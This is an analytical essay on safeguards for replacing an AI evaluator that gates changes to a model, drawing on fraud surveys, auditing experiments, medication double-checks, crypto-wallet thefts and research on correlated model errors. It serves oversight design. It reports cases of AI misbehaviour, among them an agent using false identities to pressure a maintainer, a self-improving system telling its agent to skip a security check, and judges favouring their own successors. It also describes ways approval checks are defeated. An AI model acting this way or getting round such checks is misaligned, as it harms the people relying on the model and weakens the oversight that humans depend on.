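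High percentages can also come from a small electorate. In March 2026, holders had delegated only about 15.7 percent of the currency in circulation for voting, so 67 percent of the active vote was about 10.5 percent of the supply. The 20 largest representatives held 63.6 percent of the voting power and the 50 largest held 84.8 percent, so between 21 and 50 representatives could reach 67 percent on their own.

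### Rules that expire

E's veto is dangerous partly because E stays in office when nobody can agree. A proposal for controlling AI chips changes what happens by default. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) would put a second processor beside each chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check or enforce rules on how people use the chip. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set these rules.

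Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the same series, suggest requiring every approver to sign a new set of rules, which would expire after perhaps three months. If the approvers could not all agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, could extend the current ones. Without an extension, the chip would stop working or fall back on a restrictive set of baseline rules.

Unanimity prevents a coalition from using the rules against one state, but new rules can then be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Under a k-of-n rule, the other states could slow down the chips that one state mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto. They know of no clear mechanism that would keep the rules neutral, except possibly rules about future rules, which might require every later set of rules to treat all states' chips alike.

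They also list ratchets as an option. A ratchet lets a rule move in only one direction. Soni's rule that only a human may loosen the policy is a partial ratchet. A strict ratchet would make it impossible to correct a rule that was too tight. It would also be hard to apply to evaluators, because often neither of two evaluators is simply stricter than the other.

Expiry may be the most useful of these ideas for the developer. Suppose E's appointment lasts six months and changes to M stop when it ends, unless the approvers renew it or install a successor. E then gains nothing by blocking E2, but anyone whose vote is needed for a renewal can threaten a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie accept easier extensions for this reason, but they warn that an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If E's approvals remained valid after E2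 took over, M's developers could similarly submit each change to whichever evaluator was more likely to accept it.

### Where the chain begins

Each of these systems traces the authority for a new rule back to an older one, so something has to come first.

| System | What authorises a change | What the chain starts from |
|---|---|---|
| The Update Framework | Enough old keys and enough new keys | A root file that comes with the software |
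| Cardano | Votes under the thresholds in force | The founders' rules and an interim committee |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | The approvers' signatures | Public keys that the manufacturer installs |
| Execution admission (Wang and colleagues) | Approvals under the frozen membership and threshold | A constitution that they assume is adequate |

None of these starting points can prove itself sound. Wang and colleagues test a case where the constitution's list of requirements is consistent but incomplete. Their gate does not detect the omission, which they classify as a limit of the method. Cardano also depends on continuing acceptance, much as Suber argued law does. An upgrade takes effect only if enough operators install the new software. The required share was 70 percent for one upgrade in 2024 and 85 percent for another in 2025.

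The developer's chain starts with whoever wrote the first list of approvers. If the chief executive can rewrite that list alone, they can get around the 3-of-4 rule whenever they want.

### A procedure for replacing E

A developer could combine these safeguards as follows.

1. Freeze E and E2, with all their settings, and record a fingerprint of each. Any later edit restarts the process.
2. Prepare a protected reference set of cases with known answers, some containing deliberate faults. Nobody who works on E, E2 or M can read or change it.
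3. Run E and E2 on every case and compare both with the known answers.
4. Run both on recent real changes to M as well. Give the disagreements to independent judges, without telling them which evaluator gave which verdict, and include some cases on which the two agreed.
5. Collect written objections from E's team. The other four approvers then vote under the rule that applied before the proposal.
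6. Wait for a fixed period before E2 takes over.
7. Publish the versions, scores, votes and reasons to people outside the team.
8. Keep E ready to return, and name in advance who can bring it back.

The comparison in step 3 has to be case by case, because E2 can catch more faults in total and still miss some that E catches. Suppose the reference set has 100 faulty changes, of which E catches 90 and E2 catches 94.

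| | E2 catches the fault | E2 misses it |
|---|---|---|
| E catches the fault | 86 | 4 |
| E misses it | 8 | 2 |

E2 has the higher score, but it misses four faults that E catches. If all four are changes that switch off the activity log, the approvers may well prefer E. E2's higher score may also be luck. The evaluators differ on 12 cases, and if they were equally good, E2 would do better on at least eight of those about 19 percent of the time. Even an evaluator that catches all 100 faults could miss up to about 3 percent of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence.

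Judging only the disagreements would miss any blind spot that E and E2 share. In the original example, E2 agreed with E on every case anyone had tried, so there would have been nothing to judge. The reference set therefore needs deliberate faults, and the judges need to see some of the agreements.

The delay gives people time to notice a mistake and can also reduce self-interest. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change that Congress makes to its own pay cannot take effect until after the next election of representatives. *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain governance, describes a similar delay in Tezos, another self-amending blockchain, where an adoption period of about two weeks lets users prepare for an upgrade. But the survey notes that the system cannot speed up for an urgent problem, and that voters can sell their holdings before the change they voted for takes effect. A developer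 could deal with urgent problems by letting a smaller group suspend M's changes immediately but not install a new evaluator.

During the delay, each change to M could require acceptance from both E and E2. This would block any change that E rejects, but it would also block more good changes.

Bringing E back doesn't undo what E2 has already accepted. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a research system by Iacob and colleagues whose evaluators evolve, records which evaluators affected each score and erases the scores that depended on a displaced evaluator. If the developer keeps the same kind of record for approvals, E can re-examine every change to M that E2 accepted.

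### Should evaluators improve automatically?

A careful replacement procedure takes time, and meanwhile M may become too capable for E to evaluate. Iacob and colleagues argue that people should improve the evaluation of any self-improving system "systematically and automatically" so that it keeps up. In their experience, a search with a fixed evaluator eventually stalls because the evaluator can't distinguish between the strong candidates. An outdated evaluator is also a safety problem, since it may accept changes it can no longer assess.

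Their results suggest that better evaluators help. A coding agent from their system solved 82.1 percent of held-out programming problems, compared with 75.0 percent for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Their best writing agent had 40.5 percent of its papers accepted, compared with 21.8 percent, but the reviewers were AI systems and one came from the same project. The gains on mathematical proofs were smaller, and a hand-built system still produced more complete ones.

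At each checkpoint, the system estimates every evaluator's accuracy on the fixed cases and compares the 5th percentiles of those estimates. If an incumbent gets 90 of 100 cases right, its 5th percentile is about 0.84. A challenger that gets 19 of 20 right has a higher raw score, but its 5th percentile is about 0.79, so the incumbent stays. When both are tested on the same number of cases, the one with the higher raw score wins, so a challenger with 91 of 100 right replaces an incumbent with 90. E2 would therefore have replaced E in the example above, despite missing the four faults that E caught.

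Scoring every evaluator on the same cases prevents one kind of decline. If each estimate is within η of the evaluator's true score on those cases, the winner's true score can be at most 2η below the incumbent's. If the estimates stay fixed, these losses do not add up over many replacements, because each winner's estimate is at least as high as the last one's. There is no such limit when each evaluator picks its successor. But scores on the shared cases would still not reveal the fault in E2 if none of those cases had missing logs.

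The team also trains reviewers on papers outside the fixed cases. Some of its AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, so the system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with AI-written and human-written papers. But the reward treats every such acceptance as a mistake, whatever the paper's quality, so the system relies on the human-labelled cases to stop the reviewer from rejecting everything.

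Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, its scores may rise because it is measuring something different. They describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some benchmark tasks led a self-improving system to tell its programming agent to skip a standard security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark.

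Keeping pace may not require full automation. In the simplified code that Iacob and colleagues published, the gap between checkpoints doubles each time to limit the rescoring of old agents. A run of 1,000 evaluations then has only ten checkpoints, the last just after the halfway point. People would have at most ten replacements to approve for each evaluator, and could do so without slowing most of the search. An evaluator that only guides a search can also change often if another gate decides what takes effect, but E is the gate that makes that decision.

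### Machine checks instead of a human

*Infinity Machine* tests a more direct substitute for human approval. Normally, when an agent proposes an evaluator, the system keeps it inactive until a person approves it. The autonomous mode replaces that approval with three checks. A protected program runs the new evaluator on at least four cases with known outcomes. Another agent then tries to build invalid solutions that the evaluator will accept, and the program tests each one. After the search, an agent that has never seen the evaluator writes its own checker and verifies the final result.

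The system ran three times in this mode, for about 27 dollars in total. In the first run, the second agent found that the record to beat was out of date. The evaluator's author had found a published code with 215 words, but a public leaderboard already had one with 223. Without that check, the system could have copied the leaderboard's code and reported it as a discovery. Across the three runs, the evaluators rejected all 65 invalid solutions that the agents built. None of the runs improved on an existing record.

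In the second run, all three checks missed a serious error. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the evaluator reversed the scoring range, so a design with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The calibration had checked that the evaluator measured each design correctly but not that better designs scored higher. The final check examines only the highest-scoring solution, so a record-breaking design would have gone unreported. A person had to find the error and work out the missing test.

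These tasks suit automatic approval unusually well because a program can verify the answers exactly. No existing program can verify the safety of a change to M exactly, and the reference cases for E2 can contain only the kinds of fault that someone has already thought of.

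## How do these rules fail in organisations run by people?

Companies, regulators and hospitals relied on second approvers long before AI developers did, and their experience shows how the practice can fail. Approvers may collude, depend on the party they judge, approve without checking, or turn out not to be separate parties.

### Approvers who cheat together

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

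| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. Another possible explanation is that large thefts need more people. Investigators volunteered these cases, so the sample is not random, and it excludes undiscovered fraud. The figures also don't show how often a group defeated a rule requiring several approvals. In a third of all cases, the main weakness was a lack of internal controls.

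The accomplices were other employees in 48 percent of cases, suppliers in 29 percent and customers in 11 percent. Separating duties inside a company does little to stop collusion with suppliers or customers. A supplier who shares the proceeds can send a false invoice that honest employees approve.

In another 19 percent of cases, the main weakness was that someone overrode an existing control. This need not involve collusion, because the approvers may give way to a superior. Owners and executives committed only 16 percent of the frauds, but their median loss was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and their frauds typically lasted 23 months instead of 8. For the evaluator E, the equivalent would be a chief executive who orders the release team to install E's successor, E2, today and collect the signatures later.

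### Does a second official reduce bribery?

In theory, two officials should be harder to bribe than one. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of accepting a bribe, both will accept only 25 percent of the time. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with a game in which a client could offer an official up to 12 units of money. An official who accepted received triple the amount and could do the client a favour, which earned the client 16 units but cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public was either four other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders.

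In one version, two officials had to decide together. Each received the full tripled bribe, so that their incentives matched those of an official acting alone. If they disagreed, they voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could message each other for a minute. Any disagreement after that counted as a refusal, so either official could block the deal.

In Schikora's experiment, corrupt deals were more common with two officials than with one. A client could not enforce a deal, because an official could keep the bribe and do nothing in return. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who honoured the deal could expect more bribes. Schikora concludes that pairs were better than individuals at pursuing this strategy, and that arguments about profit crowded out concern for other people in the pairs' messages.

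Other experiments suggest that the effect of a second approver depends on the setup. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, placed the second approver on the briber's side. This had no effect when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The pairs could not talk to each other, so Imke Horten, a master's student at the University of Passau, tested whether communication explained the conflicting results. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a bribe worked only if both officials accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

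| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Each official's acceptance rate | 50% | 52% |
| Both accept, if their choices were independent | 25% | 27% |
| Both accept, as observed | 25% | 41% |

When the pairs couldn't chat, they behaved as the simple calculation predicts. Chatting hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it helped the two make the same choice. This is weak evidence, from a seminar paper with 177 participants who played for snacks. The experiment also had no group in which one official decided alone, so it can't show whether adding a second official reduces bribery overall. Still, the result fits the idea that a second approver loses much of their value once the two approvers can coordinate.

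A developer could therefore ask the approvers of E2 to record a first vote before they confer. Discussion is still useful, since one approver may have noticed a fault that the others missed, but the developer could see from the record who changed their mind afterwards. Changing the panel's members between decisions would also give them less chance to build the kind of trust that Schikora's pairs developed.

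Even a group that has won over every approver must hide its actions from everyone else. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and suppliers. Organisations with surprise audits had median losses about 50 percent lower than those without, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

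Compulsory leave can help too, because somebody else has to take over the work. ACFE found that 12 percent of perpetrators had control issues or were unwilling to share their duties. Only 32 percent of victim organisations with at least 100 employees used job rotation or compulsory leave, and 8 percent of smaller ones did.

### Auditors whom the factory pays

An approver may have a strong reason to say yes even without a secret agreement with anyone. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

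The scheme had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could remove the certification of anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

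Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
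- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but independent checks found that only 56 percent were. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just under the limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73 percent of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the independent readings.

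The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, narrowing the gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the factory was in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

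The experiment cannot show how much each feature contributed, because all the factories in the new system received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the features depend on one another. A higher fee would achieve little without the repeated readings, because a factory could still bribe the auditor. Repeated readings alone would be a weak incentive if factories chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

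If the team that develops the model M chooses the people who test E2, pays them from its own budget and decides whether to rehire them, the testers have the same incentives as the old auditors in Gujarat. Adding a second tester on the same terms would change very little, because the team could choose two lenient ones. It would be better if somebody outside the team assigned and paid the testers and had others repeat a random sample of their work. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and made the assignments themselves. A permanent scheme must give those powers to somebody, as must laws on auditing AI developers.

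### Two signatures and one check

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order without knowing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals part of their conclusion, perhaps by naming the drug and dose while handing over the syringe.

Independent checks are rare in practice. The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that even where nurses perform more than 90 percent of the required double-checks, only about 1 percent are fully independent. Observers in a Sydney children's hospital watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required a double-check. They recorded 36 independent checks, 3,296 primed checks and 231 that were incomplete or missing.

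The second nurse made no measurable difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high partly because any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. Each double-check took about 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which came to roughly 133 hours a day across the hospital.

For other drugs, the double-check was optional. When nurses chose to double-check, there were 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they did not. Nurses may check more carefully when they are unsure about a dose and have asked for help. But the observers did not assign the checks at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed from the others.

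*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, describes how primed checks develop. The hospital required two signatures, and nurses who had little time used primed checks as a practical way to get the second one. The task was also repetitive. One nurse said of a dose that had not changed for several shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". People who approve AI agents' actions all day may tire in a similar way.

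A second person can check the right detail and still miss the mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors occurred before the double-check and could still have been caught, but all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't recognise the error.

Independent checks work better, though not as well as a simple calculation would predict. In a randomised simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave drugs with deliberate errors in the prescriptions or doses. One nurse checking alone found 66.3 percent of the errors. If the errors one nurse missed were unrelated to those the other missed, a pair would have found 1 − 0.337² = 88.6 percent, but pairs who checked independently found only 77.7 percent.

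Some errors are probably hard for anyone to notice, which would explain part of the gap. Another reason is that people make less effort when they know somebody else will check. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Working in pairs, they did no better than alone, while experienced nurses improved from finding 63.2 percent of errors alone to 82.5 percent in pairs.

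The wider evidence on double-checking is mixed. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double-checks caught more planted errors than single checks, but most nurses in both groups missed them. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses under double-checking and 2.98 under single-checking. At those rates, double-checking would prevent about one error per 1,160 doses. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* concludes that there is too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm, partly because most studies don't establish whether the checks were independent.

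For E2, a primed check might mean that an approver opens the proposal, sees that a respected colleague has written "looks fine" and signs. The developer could hide earlier verdicts from each approver until they have recorded their own view and the evidence for it. It could also occasionally submit test proposals with planted faults to see whether approvers find them. Approvers will have more time for this if the developer asks for several approvals only on important decisions.

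### What the Bybit signers saw

Careful approvers can still sign the wrong thing if somebody controls what they see. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in an attack the FBI blamed on North Korea. The money was in a wallet that released funds only after several authorised people had signed.

The attackers had altered the web software that the signers used. On screen, the transaction looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but it gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers approved it, and the system accepted their signatures because they were genuine.

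The rule ensured that enough authorised people signed the transaction, but not that they knew what it would do. A fingerprint of the transaction would not have solved this on its own, because the signatures already covered the exact data that the system executed. Only the description on the screen was false. The screen was also a common cause of failure, like those that dominated the earlier calculation of failure rates, because one altered program misled all the signers. Another signer who relied on the same display would probably have signed too.

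The remedy is to give approvers a second way to see what they are approving. At least one of them could use separate software, on a separate computer, to work out what the transaction will do. Similarly, if the release program shows the approvers a summary of E2, one of them should produce another summary directly from the files the developer intends to install, using tools that the release team doesn't control.

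### Separate keys under one roof

The Vietnamese company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its video game *Axie Infinity*. In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million from the system that moved money between Ronin and Ethereum, a larger blockchain. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game Axie Infinity, ran another. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO allowed it to sign on the DAO's behalf. They stopped using the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The attackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems and used that permission to obtain the fifth and last signature they needed. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw money.

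At first, an attacker who broke into Sky Mavis could obtain four keys, so a threshold of five just met the lower bound given earlier. The temporary permission then put a fifth key within reach, but the threshold stayed at five. The list of nine validators still looked correct, although one organisation could now approve a withdrawal by itself.

After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine. This made an attack harder, but the system could then tolerate only one unavailable validator. The higher threshold would also have failed in the same way if enough validators had later shared their keys or permissions. A developer should therefore count the parties who control the keys, including anyone with borrowed authority, and repeat the count whenever an arrangement changes. Temporary permissions should expire automatically so that nobody has to remember to withdraw them.

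### When extra guards make a site less secure

Adding people can fail to fix old weaknesses and can also create new ones. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made this argument about nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). His first concern was insiders, because a new guard who can help stop a thief also gains access to the site and knowledge of its defences, and might help a thief instead.

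Suppose each guard has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to help a thief, and one such guard is enough for a theft to succeed. With five guards, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. With twenty guards, it is 18 percent. The figures are illustrative, but they show that adding guards can reduce security if any one of them can enable a theft alone.

Sagan's second concern was that guards may become less watchful because they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder, much as the less experienced nurses found fewer errors when a second check was coming. The third was overcompensation, in which managers who believe they have better protection take greater risks. At the developer, M's team might submit more dangerous changes because it trusts five approvers to catch any mistake. Sagan did not rule out adding guards, but he wanted organisations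 to consider these effects first.

The insider calculation applies to access to the server that runs E. If each new approver also receives an administrator's account on that server, every appointment adds someone who might be able to install E2 alone. The developer can avoid this by giving approvers the evidence and a vote, but no power to change the server. The calculation does not apply directly to votes under a threshold rule, because one dishonest approver cannot supply three approvals.

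### Which failures would more approvers mend?

As the earlier calculations showed, adding approvers helps most when they make mistakes independently and the threshold rises with their number. A higher threshold also protects against stolen keys if approvers store their keys separately.

The benefit against collusion is less certain. About 69 percent of the frauds in ACFE's survey had one or two perpetrators, so a rule requiring three people's consent might have forced many of them to recruit somebody else. Some would have given up or approached someone who reported them, but others might have found a willing accomplice. The other 31 percent already involved at least three people. Some of those people were outsiders or had no power to approve anything, so the survey can't show how many frauds a stricter rule would have stopped.

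More approvers would do little about the other failures. A Gujarat factory could have hired two lenient auditors as easily as one. Additional signers at Bybit would have seen the same false screen, and a third nurse might have repeated what the first two had said. Extra validators at Ronin would have helped only if other organisations had actually controlled them and the threshold had also risen. No number of approvals protects against an executive who can suspend the rule, so the developer has to remove that power or give it to someone who gains nothing from using it.

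## What changes when the evaluators and approvers are AI systems?

If the developer gives all five places on its approval panel to AI agents, each with its own name, key and instructions, the release program counts five principals. But if all five agents use the same underlying model, one blind spot in that model can produce five approvals. Ronin reached a similar position only after Sky Mavis had borrowed another organisation's signature, whereas these approvers were never separate.

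### Counting the approvers

Identities are also easy to create. A company that wants a second human approver has to find and pay a person, whereas one operator can open a hundred agent accounts in an afternoon. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes tying every agent to a responsible human owner, which would let a developer count all of one owner's agents as a single approver. Two owners may still rent the same model, so the developer would also need to record which model each agent uses.

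Agents can also pass a request around until one of them accepts it. If each of 20 reviewers has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a bad change, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Independent errors protect a panel that votes together, but they increase the risk when one acceptance is enough, because each new reviewer is another chance for a mistake. The developer can prevent this by attaching a refusal to the proposal, so that it still applies when the request reaches another reviewer. A fixed procedure should also choose the reviewers, as in He and Yu's validator panels.

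Suppose E judges changes to M, and another evaluator, F, judges changes to a different model. If each approves the other's replacement, neither has voted on its own replacement, so a program that compares keys won't detect a violation. But if E and F run on the same model, that model has approved both replacements.

### Restraints that agents lack

Human approvers have reasons to be careful besides the written rules. Shajari lists professional duties, supervision, performance incentives and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation. An employee may have permission to do something and still hold back because it seems wrong in the circumstances.

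Some of these controls have software equivalents. Separation of duties can become a requirement for independent approval, written procedures can become machine-readable policy, and supervision can become a step that waits for a person. But an agent has no licence or career to lose, and Shajari argues that organisations cannot assume it will recognise an exceptional case and limit itself. Legal liability stays with the people and companies that deploy it.

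Some remedies borrowed from human institutions depend partly on pay, which an AI reviewer does not receive. In Gujarat, the repeated readings worked partly because auditors earned more when their figures were accurate. A developer can also recheck a random sample of an AI reviewer's verdicts, but this helps only if somebody uses the results to correct or replace the reviewer.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

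Engineers faced the problem of separateness long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

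Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs.

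Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. The common faults the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities, so the joint failures were not confined to students who had shared a classroom. For example, four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer keeps only a few digits.

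People who never communicate can make the same mistake because some problems are harder than others. Suppose 1 in 100 changes to M is tricky, and two reviewers each independently miss half of the tricky changes but none of the ordinary ones. Each reviewer then misses 0.5 percent of all changes. Both miss a quarter of the tricky ones, which is 0.25 percent of all changes. That is a hundred times the 0.0025 percent you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

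The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence where the required reliability is extremely high. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad changes get past both of two reviewers, a developer would need to test the pair on about 30,000 bad changes and find that none got past both.

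### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models have more in common than the students did, because their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time.

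Using a different company's model helped only slightly. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the second, where agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. If a developer upgrades its reviewers, each may therefore make fewer errors, but they may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain. A vendor's name can also be misleading. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

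These figures concern which wrong answer two models choose, but a reviewer who can only approve or reject has just one way to be wrong. For a panel, how often the members fail on the same cases matters more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

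If n forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the original error variance. Averaging three models with r = 0.77 therefore removes only 15 percent of the variance, while averaging three people with r = 0.2 removes 53 percent. Any number of models with the same correlation is equivalent to fewer than 1.3 independent forecasters (1/0.77). The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from earlier research on different questions. Part of the correlation may also come from the questions, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

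Majority voting can do worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On average, 87 percent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, usually at least one model had the correct answer. Letting any single reviewer block a change would use more of that knowledge, but it would also block many good changes.

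### Judges and their relatives

An AI reviewer may also prefer work that resembles its own. This preference is hard to measure, because a good model's answers deserve high marks from every judge, including itself. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated self-preference from answer quality using four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

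The researchers measured family bias by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others also picks up differences in answer quality. On that measure, Qwen seemed strongly biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. With the answers held fixed, Yi's received 49.7 percent support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1 percent from the other three. Qwen's received 62.0 percent from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4 percent from the other three. All four families' answers received more support from their own family's judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for human opinions of the answers' quality.

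Familiar wording may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, as other text, and controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61 percent. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

Only some models favour their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a family preference in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral ones, and one small Llama model marked its own work down. *UDA* (2025) reported bias ranging from −38 to +90 percent across judges on one set of questions. A developer therefore has to measure its own evaluator's bias rather than apply a standard correction. The example most relevant to replacing E comes from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), in which one judge of images and text tended to favour its own successor models.

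Changing an AI judge's instructions has done little to reduce its self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested AI judges of medical answers, the preference was just as strong without a marking guide. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the preference by only about 8 percent, so hiding the model's name offers little protection. Training may matter more, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies a judge's later training data as one influence on its self-preference.

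The most promising approach is to measure which reviewers fail together and choose the panel accordingly, as He and Yu's diversity conditions do. In their artificial tests, dropping those conditions let many more unsafe changes through.

### Developers' models as their own judges

AI developers already use their models to evaluate those same models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude models lead under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If the same model rated both months, a constant preference for Claude's work is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Using a different model for each month could distort the comparison more.

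A judge's own ability also limits what it can measure. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key for others, it overrated weaker models, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it marked them wrong on questions that only they had answered correctly. If E marks E2 this way, it will penalise E2 for the improvements that justify replacing E.

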